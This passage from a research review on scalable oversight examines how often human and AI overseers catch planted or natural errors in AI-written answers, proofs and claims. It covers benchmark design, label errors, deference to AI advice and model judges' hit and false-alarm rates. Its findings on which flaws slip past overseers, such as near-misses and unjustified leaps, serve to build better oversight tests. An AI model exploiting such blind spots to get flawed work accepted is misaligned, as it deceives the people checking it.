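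*Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) planted errors in the source material. One question asked how the basketball player Caitlin Clark's debut affected attendance at women's professional games in 2024. The original passage reported a 48% rise, and the altered passage said 35%. A model read the altered passage and wrote an answer in its own words. Overseers then compared that answer with the original passage. This method can produce a known error in natural prose, but only 49% of the answers simply repeated the planted claim. Many of the others declined to answer or avoided the subject.

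Natural errors show what a particular model gets wrong, but they may go out of date when a newer model replaces it. Another drawback is that the correct and flawed answers usually belong to different questions. In Adversarial MedQA, for example, the correct answers are to questions that GPT-4 could handle. GPQA Diamond Plus has both a correct and a flawed solution for every question, so some of its correct solutions are to problems the overseer may find baffling. The table shows how four models from 2024 and early 2025 did on each dataset.

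| Overseer | MedQA hit rate | MedQA false-alarm rate | GPQA hit rate | GPQA false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% | 5% | 92% | 42% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 0% | 96% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 2% | 75% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 0% | 68% | 46% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks lenient on the medical answers (*c* = 0.43) and suspicious on the scientific ones (*c* = −0.60). The two datasets also differ in subject, and the medical set has only 62 correct answers, so this gap may not be due only to how the flawed answers were made. Still, anyone who tested these models on only one dataset would have misjudged how readily they reject answers.

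Specialists must also find natural errors before anyone can count them, and they often disagree. In CELS, at least two specialists read every sentence. Recchia and colleagues excluded from scoring the 18% of the 4,843 sentences in which only one specialist saw a problem. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but the excluded sentences probably include some of the subtlest flaws.

### Errors chosen because they fooled someone

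Keeping only the errors that fooled an overseer guarantees that they are deceptive, but makes that overseer look worse than others. Suppose overseers X and Y each catch 70 of 100 flawed answers, and 15 answers fool both. If researchers keep only the 30 that fooled X, then X scores 0% on the new test and Y scores 50%, although they did equally well on the full set. X may do somewhat better on a second attempt if some of its misses were lapses, but the comparison is still unfair.

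Python650 has this bias. Its flawed half consists of 325 programs whose bugs an early version of GPT-4 missed, so comparing that version with other models on them would be unfair. Choosing the errors with an overseer that will not be tested is fairer, though it still penalises models that tend to miss the same bugs. Recchia and colleagues filtered only the flawed programs, whereas a balanced filter would also have selected correct programs that GPT-4 had wrongly rejected.

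Selection also concentrates labelling mistakes. Suppose 1,000 answers are labelled "flawed" but 20 are correct. An overseer that accepts 10% of flawed answers and 95% of correct ones will accept 98 of the truly flawed answers and 19 of the mislabelled ones. The share of wrong labels therefore rises from 2% in the original set to 16% among the answers that "fooled" the overseer. Python650 is fairly safe from this because the researchers ran test cases to confirm each bug before selecting any, but few subjects allow such a check.

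### Whether the trap works

People and models can also write wrong options from scratch. This lets researchers control the subject and length, but it relies on guesses about which options will seem correct to someone else. Three benchmarks tested those guesses.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can answer questions as people of 1831–1930 would have. In one version, the researchers calculated the probability a model assigned to the wording of each option and counted the most probable option as its choice. Human editors had marked some distractors in advance as the strongest. On the 346 hardest questions, models assigned those distractors a higher probability than the authentic answer 64% of the time. The rate was 55% for distractors written by models, 39% for those written by people and 17% for negations of the right answer. The editors evidently predicted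 strong distractors better than the Swiss clinicians described earlier predicted weak ones.

There are two reasons to be careful with the 64%. The editors classed these distractors as "partially valid", so some would be unsuitable for a test in which an overseer must accept or reject. The scoring also favors familiar style. Most of the strongest distractors came from language models, and models trained mainly on recent text can assign higher probability to modern phrasing than to genuine Victorian prose. Some distractors may therefore have won because of their phrasing rather than the plausibility of their content.

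*Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez et al., 2026) compared human and generated distractors within the same questions. The benchmark uses silent video clips of young children, mostly with caregivers. In 896 questions about how one person responded to another, a human annotator wrote one distractor and Qwen3-VL-32B wrote two. When the 17 models tested answered wrongly, they chose the human distractor 22% of the time and each generated one 39% of the time on average. If the distractors had been equally appealing, each would have been chosen 33% of the time. Models from the Qwen family showed no sign of avoiding the Qwen-written options.

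Huynh and colleagues did not establish that every generated option was wrong, so models may have chosen some because they were true of the clip. This is unlikely to explain most of the errors, because human raters answered 94% of a sample of these questions correctly, whereas the models were wrong about half the time. The generated options may also share a style that attracts choices, which is harder to rule out.

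In the third benchmark, the near-misses attracted people but apparently not models. *Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) gave both groups visual puzzles based on intelligence tests. In the paper-folding puzzle, the test-taker sees someone fold a sheet and punch a hole in it, then chooses the picture of the unfolded sheet. One of the three wrong pictures closely resembles the right one. If wrong answers were random, a third of them would fall on that picture. People's errors departed from this pattern and leaned towards the lookalike (*p* = 0.014), with a weaker trend on a mental-rotation puzzle (*p* = 0.073). Models' errors were consistent with random choice on both puzzles (*p* = 0.52 and 0.44).

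The models' overall scores may explain this. People averaged about 80% on these two puzzles, while most of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Someone who can half-solve a puzzle rules out the worst options but not the lookalike, whereas someone who cannot start has no reason to prefer it. The nominal response model gives the same prediction, since its near-miss is most popular among test-takers of middling ability. The models may still have had some preference for the lookalike, because the estimate for paper folding is compatible with odds of choosing it up to about 1.5 times those expected from chance.

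### When the label is wrong

Recchia and colleagues' checks also raised doubts about the answer keys of two established benchmarks. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions that specialists wrote to be hard even with a search engine. The new specialists disagreed with the question's author on seven of them (3.5%). For several of the seven, one of the benchmark's original checkers had also expressed doubt. For 97 of the 319 questions in Adversarial MedQA (30%), neither clinician chose the official answer.

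Both figures only estimate how many answer keys are wrong. The medical figure could be too high. The questions were hard and came from American exams, while most of the clinicians had trained in Britain, where practice differs. The researchers had also mostly picked questions where GPT-4 disagreed with the key, which would make any wrong keys more common in the sample. The GPQA figure could be too low, because the specialists reviewed a solution based on the question writer's explanation, and it is easier to go along with an explanation than to find the answer independently.

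People who check labels are overseers too, and their threshold for accepting an answer can shift. The MedQA clinicians could see GPT-4's answer while choosing their own. On the first 149 questions, the clinician who worked on the whole set agreed with GPT-4 69% of the time, although four in five of GPT-4's answers in the full dataset were wrong according to the answer key. Recchia and colleagues then told the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions. The same clinician's agreement with GPT-4 fell to 58%, and agreement with the key rose from 46% to 58%. The second group of clinicians did not change noticeably.

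Label errors limit the accuracy that any overseer can appear to have. If an overseer's true accuracy is *a* and a share *e* of the labels is wrong, then on an accept-or-reject test

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

provided that the overseer's mistakes are unrelated to the labelling mistakes. With 5% of labels wrong, a perfect overseer scores 95% and one that is right 90% of the time scores 86%. An overseer that scores 98% on this test must have reproduced some of the labelling mistakes, perhaps because it shares the labellers' misconceptions or has seen the key. If all seven disputed GPQA keys were wrong, someone who knew the right answer to every question would score 96.5%.

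Labelling mistakes do more damage among near-misses, where labels are hardest to get right. Suppose that a fifth of the answers are near-misses, that 5% of all labels are wrong, and that all the wrong labels are on near-misses. A quarter of the near-miss labels would then be wrong, and a perfect overseer would be marked correct on only 75% of the near-misses.

Rare flaws cause a similar problem. If 50 of 1,000 answers are flawed, and 5% of flawed and correct answers alike are mislabelled at random, about 48 flawed answers keep the right label, but about 48 correct answers are also labelled flawed. Of the answers labelled flawed, a perfect overseer rejects only those that are actually flawed, so its measured hit rate is 50%.

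Even accurate labels can produce a misleading score if they cover less than the overseer was asked to check. Selvam and Ghosh asked three model overseers to flag any factual error, but their labels recorded only whether an answer repeated the planted claim. The overseers flagged 19% of the answers that avoided the planted claim, which looks like a high false-alarm rate. A person reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and confirmed none of them. In 22 cases the overseer had found a different error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear. For example, one answer avoided a planted claim about the US Securities and Exchange Commission but credited the commission with an accounting rule that came from another body.

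The review does not rule out false alarms by model overseers. Only one person did it, reading the sources strictly, and Selvam and Ghosh chose the cases to cover different kinds of answer instead of sampling at random. Most of the apparent false alarms involved answers that refused the question or reported conflicting evidence. Such an answer could be sensible given the altered passages but wrong given the originals, and the overseer saw only the originals. An ordinary test of planted errors, where the "correct" answers have been properly checked, should have fewer of these cases.

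Labels for reasoning are even less reliable. Programmers were 98% accurate at deciding whether a Python650 program worked. Recchia and colleagues also collected arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for partly wrong reasons. When a programmer explained what was wrong with such an argument, the explanation matched the reference only 26% of the time. An overseer that doesn't name the flaw given in the reference may therefore have found a different one.

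### Letting models check the labels

Having people check labels is slow and expensive, which is a reason to use models instead. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) tested this on grammar benchmarks. A *minimal pair* is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, only one of which is meant to be acceptable. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs, and 12 had judged each of 1,693 Quebec French pairs. Tang and Qu counted a label as unsupported if no more than half of the judges chose the sentence labelled acceptable.

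On the English pairs, three recent models agreed with the human majority 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. Yet they found only 9% to 20% of the unsupported labels, whereas a single person found 47%. About 95% of the labels were sound, so a checker that accepts nearly every label will usually agree with the majority. The English detection rates are rough because only 19 labels were unsupported. Of the 112 unsupported French labels, the models found 38% to 46% and a single person found 50%.

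Asking the models to rate each sentence separately caught more bad labels but also flagged many good ones, and the correctly labelled pairs it flagged tended to be harder. Tang and Qu ran ten smaller models on the benchmarks and looked only at pairs whose labels people supported. The ten models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on the pairs that the main checker, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had flagged than on those it had accepted. A replication in Dutch, with the method fixed in advance, found a gap of 13.4 points. Deleting the flagged pairs raised the models' scores by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random. In French, the filter removed 426 pairs, only 85 of which had unsupported labels, and missed another 27 that did. The ranking of the ten models barely changed, so the filter mainly distorts absolute scores.

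The same thing could easily happen in a test of overseers. A model that fails to detect the flaw in a near-miss will mark the "flawed" label as a mistake. If researchers then delete the item, they remove an example of the kind of error that model overseers miss. Grammatical judgements are a different task, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

### Building a test of near-misses

A good starting point is a set of correct answers that specialists have checked in full, including details unrelated to the planned flaw. Test designers can then write several flawed versions of each, from obvious to subtle. The passage about basketball attendance reported a 48% rise to the highest total in 22 seasons. An obviously flawed version would report a fall in attendance, and a closer one would report a 35% rise. A near-miss would give the right percentage but describe the total as the highest in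 the league's history. Unless the test is about choosing between answers, each overseer should see only one version, because a second would show where to look.

Editing can leave traces, so the correct version should go through the same process as the flawed ones, with a harmless change in place of the harmful one. In Python650, GPT-4 had altered all the flawed programs, but the correct ones were as people had written them. One way to look for such traces is to show the answers to people who have neither the source nor the knowledge to judge the content. If they still pick out the flawed versions more often than chance, they are picking up on differences in length or style.

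Two specialists should then judge every version independently, without knowing which is which or where the flaw is supposed to be. They should answer the question themselves before reading the AI's answer, and list every flaw they find. A third can settle disagreements, as a computer science lecturer did for 32 Python650 problems. Some disagreements will be about the question itself. For 18 of the 48 Lojban questions in CELS, one expert argued that neither answer was grammatical. In the conference version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) count only 120 of the 192 Lojban arguments as reliable. Disputed items are worth keeping in a separate set, so readers can see how much leaving them out changes the results.

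There is more to check when the error is in the source material. Selvam and Ghosh used a model and an automatic search to check that each altered claim still made grammatical sense and would change the answer, that every altered passage agreed with the claim, that no trace of the original value remained, and that the original passages contradicted the claim. Of 300 records, 25 failed at least one check.

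The trial run needs different overseers from the real test, but of about the same ability, because *Mind's Eye* shows that a trap can work on one group and not on another. Applying the exam statistics described earlier to their verdicts will identify flaws that fool nobody and flawed answers that the best overseers accept.

Whoever runs the test should write the rules for removing items before seeing any results. The rules should remove an item and its matched partner if specialists re-examine the item and find its label wrong or debatable. If overseers do badly on an item, that is a reason to re-examine it but never enough to delete it. A model can suggest items to re-examine, as long as people also recheck a random sample of those it passed, because the models in Tang and Qu's study missed most of the bad English labels when they chose between sentences. Publishing the scores with and without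 the removed items would show whether removing them had made the test easier.

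## Experiments with human overseers

Medical researchers tested journal referees by planting errors in manuscripts long before people were asked to check chatbots. Those trials show how many errors a careful reader finds without help. Newer experiments also include correct material that people might wrongly reject, and an AI whose answers or arguments can influence them.

### Journal referees

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials. They sent the papers to referees of the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, and asked for reviews within three weeks. The referees were unpaid and knew the papers were part of a study.

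*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, reports that the 607 referees missed most of the nine major errors in each paper. They found an average of 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Referees who had received a day's training or a self-study package before the second paper found about three errors in it, compared with 2.13 for untrained referees. Six months later the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

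Yet 76% of the untrained referees recommended rejecting the second paper. A referee needs only one serious flaw to reject a paper, and each paper contained nine. If a referee had an independent 29% chance of spotting each error, the chance of finding at least one would be 95%. The real figure was probably lower, because referees varied more than this calculation assumes. *Keep calm and carry on* reports a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper, compared with the 1.4 expected if the chances were independent. When an AI answer contains a single near-miss, the overseer has only one error to catch, so the 29% is more relevant than the 95%.

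Even that figure may underestimate the referees' ability, since some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper. Referees who recommended rejection were in fact more thorough. Over 60% of them identified biased randomisation, the most frequently detected error, compared with under 40% of the others. No referee received a sound paper, so the trial has no false-alarm rate, which is needed to calculate *d*′.

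### Specialists checking claims in their own fields

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, asked doctoral students to check claims in *deep research reports*, which are long literature reviews that AI agents write after searching the web. The conditions favoured the students, who had each published in the field, proposed six research questions in it, and chosen the three resulting reports they felt most confident checking. There were 15 reports, which implies five students. The students labelled each claim as supported, contradicted or inconclusive.

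Huang and colleagues hid 143 claims with known answers among the 621. Of these, 23 were sound and 120 contained planted errors based on mistakes that AI agents make. For example, one report stated that persistence was among the factors associated with better listening scores among Duolingo language learners. The planted version called persistence the primary factor and added that motivation and age had little influence. Someone who knew the subject but did not look up the study could easily accept the planted version.

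Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, despite reporting high confidence. An overseer who rejected every claim would have scored 84%, if "contradicted" and "inconclusive" both count as rejections. With the planned ratio of one sound claim to four flawed ones, that score would have been 80%. Huang and colleagues most likely did count both labels as rejections when scoring people, since they merge the two when scoring AI checkers and classify the planted claims simply as "unsupported".

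The specialists may still have been able to tell good claims from bad, even though they scored lower than blanket rejection would have. Their score of 60.8% means 87 right verdicts and 56 wrong ones. Only 23 claims were sound, so at least 33 of the wrong verdicts came from accepting planted errors. The hit rate, the share of planted errors they rejected, was therefore between 53% and 73%. The false-alarm rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%, because so few of the claims were sound.

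The specialists also had reason to be lenient. Apart from the planted errors, 27% of the claims were unsupported, so someone who expected most claims to hold up would have been right about the reports but badly calibrated for the hidden test.

### What an AI's counter-argument adds

The specialists then did three rounds of auditing. In each round, an AI checker gave verdicts and reasons, and the specialists reviewed the claims where it disagreed with the current label. They were supposed to change the label only if the AI's evidence or reasoning was stronger. Each round used a better checker, and the last one ran on GPT-5. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then about 86%, and finally 90.9%.

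Huang and colleagues break down who was right before and after an audit. Their totals match those from the first round, and the table below converts their percentages to counts.

| Before the audit | Hidden claims | Specialist right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist and AI both right | 64 | 64 |
| Only the AI right | 40 | 32 |
| Only the specialist right | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 143 | 115 |

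The specialists did more than defer to the AI. They adopted its view in 80% of the disputes where it was right and 17% of those where it was wrong. Overall, they got 115 claims right. They would have got 87 right if they had never changed their minds, 104 if they had always sided with the AI, and 127 if they had judged every dispute correctly.

But they corrected none of the 16 claims that both sides had got wrong, and they had little occasion to, since disagreement triggers an audit. The final score of 90.9% represents 130 correct verdicts, three more than perfect judgement in the first round could have achieved. At least three of those 16 claims must therefore have been corrected in a later round, most likely because a stronger AI raised a new objection.

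An experiment with AI auditors also suggests that much of the gain came from having a second set of arguments. Huang and colleagues replaced the specialists with AI models, each of which compared its own verdicts with another model's. The verdicts after auditing were more accurate than the audited model's own in every pairing, and a weak model auditing a strong one did about as well as the reverse.

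The 90.9% describes labels that people and AI produced together, so it doesn't show that the specialists had become better at spotting errors. Testing that would require giving them new claims to check alone. The three audits also added about 50% to the time spent on the first round, and no group rechecked its work without AI help, so some of the improvement could have come from taking a second look.

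### Noticing an error without changing a rating

*EduPanel* gives both rates. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's score and reasoning for each quality, rated how much they agreed, and could revise their own score. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the participants to "verify, don't copy", but did not say that any scores had been changed.

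The analysis covers 26 planted errors and 80 sound scores. An error counted as caught if the expert rated their agreement 1 or 2 out of 5. As calculated earlier, the hit rate of 44% and false-alarm rate of 10% give a *d*′ of 1.13 and a *c* of 0.72. The experts' full range of agreement ratings gives an area under the ROC curve of 0.77, close to the 0.79 that this *d*′ predicts assuming equal spread.

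Smaller errors were harder to catch. The *d*′ values below assume the same 10% false-alarm rate throughout.

| Gap between planted and original score | Hit rate | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.7 |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.1 |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.4 |

There were no one-point errors, which would have been the closest to near-misses. The researchers also dropped planted errors that an expert could not have verified from the video alone, although real mistakes can't always be verified that way. In a video about meiosis, the narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI caught the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation when working alone, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

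Noticing an error seldom led the experts to revise their ratings. They changed 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was sound. An expert who has already given a reasonable score has no reason to change it on discovering that the AI's is wrong, so the low rate of revision on planted errors is less worrying than it seems. Only about one in six of those revisions moved towards the false score. But the experts' reluctance to revise also meant that they passed up good advice. On scores the researchers had not tampered with, seeing the AI's assessment reduced the experts' average error only from 0.87 to 0.73 points, and some of that gain may reflect practice, because there was no comparison group that rescored the videos unaided.

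Oddly, the revisions on sound scores all fell on about 15 of the 80, and roughly nine in ten experts revised their rating in those cases. Whatever the reason, the experts' decisions were far from independent, so the 960 ratings behind the 17% contain much less information than 960 independent ratings would.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In Anthropic's 2022 experiment on scalable oversight, people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. Participants credited tactics such as cross-examining the model, but *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that they could have outperformed both without checking the model at all.

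Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 of the question-answering attempts from that experiment, all on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge. Participants who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when participants sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

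One explanation is that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the others. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 47.5%. A model gets 60% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. By answering what they know and deferring otherwise, the person scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72% without assessing any arguments. If the model improves to 95%, the same strategy gives 96.5%, and the person adds only 1.5 points to the model's score instead of 12.

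The message counts only weakly support this account, because harder questions would produce both longer conversations and more mistakes. In the experiment's other task, participants answered questions about long stories they had no time to read in full. No such pattern appeared there, which fits the account, since participants could hardly have known those answers in advance.

### Two experiments on questions people could not answer

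To remove the advantage of prior knowledge, the researchers chose two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. One question was which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the paper, describes both experiments in detail.

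In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, spending about seven minutes on each. They gave an initial answer, talked to GPT-3.5 and then answered again. They knew the model was usually right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better to copy its answers.

The published figures are enough to estimate both error rates. When the researchers put the questions to the model directly beforehand, it got exactly one of each participant's four wrong, for a total of 192 wrong answers. Participants answered 72 of those questions correctly, a hit rate of 38%. To reach 71% overall, they must have rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. This gives a *d*′ of about 0.6 and a *c* of about 0.6. Even this may overstate participants' ability, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model gave them the right answer,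 despite having given the researchers a wrong one, and did not openly contradict it later. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from what the model told them. A more consistent model would give them fewer contradictions to find.

Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for each of the two options. They scored 73%, and the rest scored 69%. The preregistered test showed no overall benefit, but in an exploratory analysis, participants who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong.

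The second experiment gave people more time and access to the web. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they estimated how likely each option was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, updated their estimates, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using generative AI. Half the freelancers also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research. The researchers told the freelancers that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly.

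The guidance did not help. Participants who received it averaged 73% and the others 74%, while the AI scored 75%. Specialists assessed the guidance for the 12 questions the AI had got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggestions would lead a layperson towards the right answer.

On average, research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Their written explanations suggest why. One participant who became more confident in a wrong answer wrote, "There [was] no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI." Finding no contradiction is weak evidence when the searcher would not recognise one. Many of the AI's supporting claims may also have been true even where its conclusion was false. Programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* similarly trusted checks that could not have exposed the defect.

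Across many questions, someone who weighs evidence correctly should on average become less confident in wrong answers as they learn more, or stay equally confident. This is because findings that favour an answer are, by definition, more common when it is true than when it is false. Good evidence can occasionally mislead, so growing more confident in a wrong answer is not always irrational, but the participants became more confident in wrong answers on average.

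Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek out and favour information that fits what one already believes. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot rule out that the AI's wrong answers, of which there were only 12, concerned points on which the web is misleading, which could also be why the AI got them wrong. Showing some participants the opposite answer before the same research would distinguish these explanations. The participants' checking still had some value, as they moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

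Averaged over all the questions, the odds that participants gave the correct option roughly doubled during the research. This average would have hidden the problem, because most of the AI's answers were right, so people who only grew more confident in everything it told them would look as if they were learning.

A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points against 4 for the main group without guidance. Two of the ten scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. Participants were not assigned to this group at random, and the group was very small. Still, seeing the AI's answer first may have lowered the best scores and raised the worst.

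### Why the results differ

The table compares the designs. DeepFact's time per claim is a rough estimate from the project's total of over 400 expert-hours.

| Experiment | Time allowed or spent | Stakes | Flawed share of scored items | What participants knew | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal referees | Three-week deadline per paper | Unpaid | 100% | The papers were part of a study | 29–33% per error | No sound papers |
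| DeepFact, unaided | Perhaps 25 minutes per claim | Full pay depended on passing hidden tests | 84% | There were hidden tests | 53–73% | 0–100% |
| *EduPanel* | A viewing of each video, then a review of the AI's scores | Paid for their time | 25% | The AI could be wrong | 44% | 10% |
| Conversation with GPT-3.5 | About 7 minutes per question | Half knew of a possible £6 bonus | 25% | The AI was usually right | 38% | About 18% |
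| Web research on GPT-4's answers | About 20 minutes per question | 39 of 106 earned $15 per right answer | 25% | The AI was usually right | Accuracy of 73–74% | Accuracy of 73–74% |

Differences in the share of flawed items explain much of the apparent disagreement. An overseer with the *EduPanel* experts' two rates would score 79% on a test where a quarter of the items are flawed, but 51% on DeepFact's hidden claims. By that standard, DeepFact's specialists did rather well at 61%, even though the freelancers scored 74%.

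The share of flawed items also determines which thoughtless strategy an overseer has to beat. If a share *p* of the answers is flawed, checking gives higher accuracy than accepting everything only when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*F*

When a quarter of the answers are flawed, overseers are more accurate than a policy of accepting every answer only if their hit rate is more than three times their false-alarm rate. The *EduPanel* experts met this condition, with a hit rate of 44% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The people who talked to GPT-3.5 did not, with rates of 38% and 18%, which is why they scored lower than the model. Their checking could still have been worthwhile if misses were much worse than false alarms.

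Money seems to matter little. In the first of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, telling people about the bonus made no significant difference. In the second, the 39 freelancers who earned $15 for each right answer were no more accurate overall than the others, and they too became more confident in wrong answers after research. However, the researchers also changed the instructions, which confounds this second comparison. It is also unclear whether more time helps. The freelancers had almost three times as long per question as the people who talked to GPT-3.5, but were no more accurate than the AI they were checking.

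Warnings may matter more, though none of these experiments randomly assigned them. One of the clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* deferred less to GPT-4 after receiving one. Telling people that an AI is usually right presumably makes them defer more. This is true of most AI systems that people use, so an experiment that leaves it out may overstate how vigilant overseers would be at work.

Perhaps the most important difference is when the participants did their research. DeepFact's specialists researched each claim and recorded a verdict before they saw an AI's argument, so when the AI disagreed, they could compare its argument with their own findings. The freelancers recorded a first guess but did their research only after reading the AI's answer, and many used it to look for objections to that answer. DeepFact's participants were also specialists, while the freelancers mostly knew nothing about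 the subject, so the order cannot explain all of the difference in results. Randomly assigning specialists to see the AI's verdict either before or after their own research would show how much the order matters.

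## Tests of model overseers, alone and in panels

Model overseers are cheaper to test than people. Researchers can show one model hundreds of answers, run it again, and compare a dozen models on the same material. They can also pool the verdicts of several models in the hope that one will catch what the others miss. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from tests on mathematical proofs and scientific papers, where specialists can pinpoint a flaw.

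### Judging advanced proofs

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, had ten models judge 888 AI-written proofs that experts with PhD-level training also marked. The proofs ranged in level from undergraduate courses to doctoral qualifying exams. One problem was to show that, among all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. The AI's proof shows that a shortest curve, if one exists, must bend equally everywhere and so be a circle, but it doesn't show that a shortest curve exists. Like the three-line proof about multiples of 3, it reaches a true conclusion but skips a necessary step.

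GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 95 valid proofs and accepted 112 invalid ones. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open-weight model, rejected 17 valid proofs and accepted 251 invalid ones. These counts are hard to turn into rates because Kong and colleagues do not state how many of the 888 proofs were valid, and no single split between valid and invalid proofs fits both models. The table therefore uses their published rates, averaged over four runs, for seven of the ten models.

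| Overseer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ | *c* | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 73.3% | 21.1% | 1.43 | 0.09 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 21.9% | 1.32 | 0.12 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 55.2% | 8.5% | 1.50 | 0.62 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 33.1% | 0.82 | 0.03 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 6.0% | 1.53 | 0.79 | 64.4 |
| Intern-S2 | 38.7% | 4.8% | 1.38 | 0.98 | 55.0 |
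| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 3.6% | 1.49 | 1.05 | 54.4 |

GPT-5.5 and Intern-S2 have almost the same sensitivity. They differ mainly in criterion, since Intern-S2 needs far more evidence of an error before it rejects a proof. The raw counts support this. GPT-5.5's figures imply about 450 valid and 420 invalid proofs, and with that split Intern-S2's *d*′ would be about 1.5.

This conclusion assumes that valid and invalid proofs vary equally in how wrong they look. If invalid proofs varied one and a half times as much as valid ones, the distance between the two averages would be 1.74 for GPT-5.5 and 1.23 for Intern-S2, which is a real difference in skill. Confidence ratings could show which assumption is correct, but the overseers gave only verdicts and reasons.

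The headline score, *balanced F1*, is the harmonic mean of the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of invalid proofs rejected. It is low whenever either share is low, so an extreme threshold reduces it sharply. Claude Opus 4.8 has the lowest balanced F1 even though its sensitivity (*d*′) is among the highest. GPT-5.2 scores more than 11 points higher, with a *d*′ little more than half of Claude's. A stricter instruction might raise Claude's score, but adjusting GPT-5.2's threshold would probably help less because it is already near the midpoint.

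The threshold still matters to anyone relying on the verdicts. If half the proofs are invalid, 25% of those GPT-5.5 accepts are invalid, compared with 39% of those Intern-S2 accepts.

Some of the misses are minor, because Kong and colleagues treat a proof as fully correct only if the experts found neither a fatal error nor a recoverable one, such as a slip in notation. In 11 of GPT-5.5's 112 misses, the proof merely cited the wrong earlier step for an otherwise correct statement. Unjustified leaps were the most common error the models missed, accounting for 51 of GPT-5.5's misses and 100 of Intern-S2's. Yet in 94 of its 95 false alarms, GPT-5.5 was too strict, for example by objecting when a proof omitted a routine step. GPT-5.5 therefore had trouble telling harmless omissions from serious ones, and changing its threshold would not fix that.

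Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which Intern-S2's repeated verdicts disagreed, which probably put that model at a disadvantage. AI opinion may also have influenced the labels, since the experts could see AI-written assessments as they worked, though they were told not to trust them.

An overseer can correctly reject a proof for the wrong reason. To check for this, another model compared each overseer's explanation with the experts' notes. A rejection earned full credit if it identified all the errors that mattered and half credit if it missed the main one. Under this scoring, GPT-5.5's score on invalid proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so its correct rejections earned about three quarters of full credit on average.

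Models that are better at writing proofs also reject more of the proofs they check. Kong and colleagues compared models' ability to write proofs with their ability to check them on 31 doctoral-level problems. Proving ability had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the score on invalid proofs, but −0.49 with the score on valid ones. Better provers may therefore catch more invalid proofs partly because they are stricter.

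### Filling in the missing step

An overseer who knows how an argument should go can fill in a missing step without noticing the omission. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AI solutions to logic puzzles. The solution derived "Controlled" from "Operational" and "Dispensers" without citing the rule that connects them. A theorem prover, a program that checks formal logic, rejected the step, but the model overseers accepted it. The rule was one of the puzzle's premises, so a lenient human marker might have forgiven the omission too.

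In an example of the opposite mistake, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rejected a valid solution that derived C in a single step from the premises that A or B must hold and that each implies C. Wu and colleagues offer both cases as illustrations and do not measure how common either mistake is.

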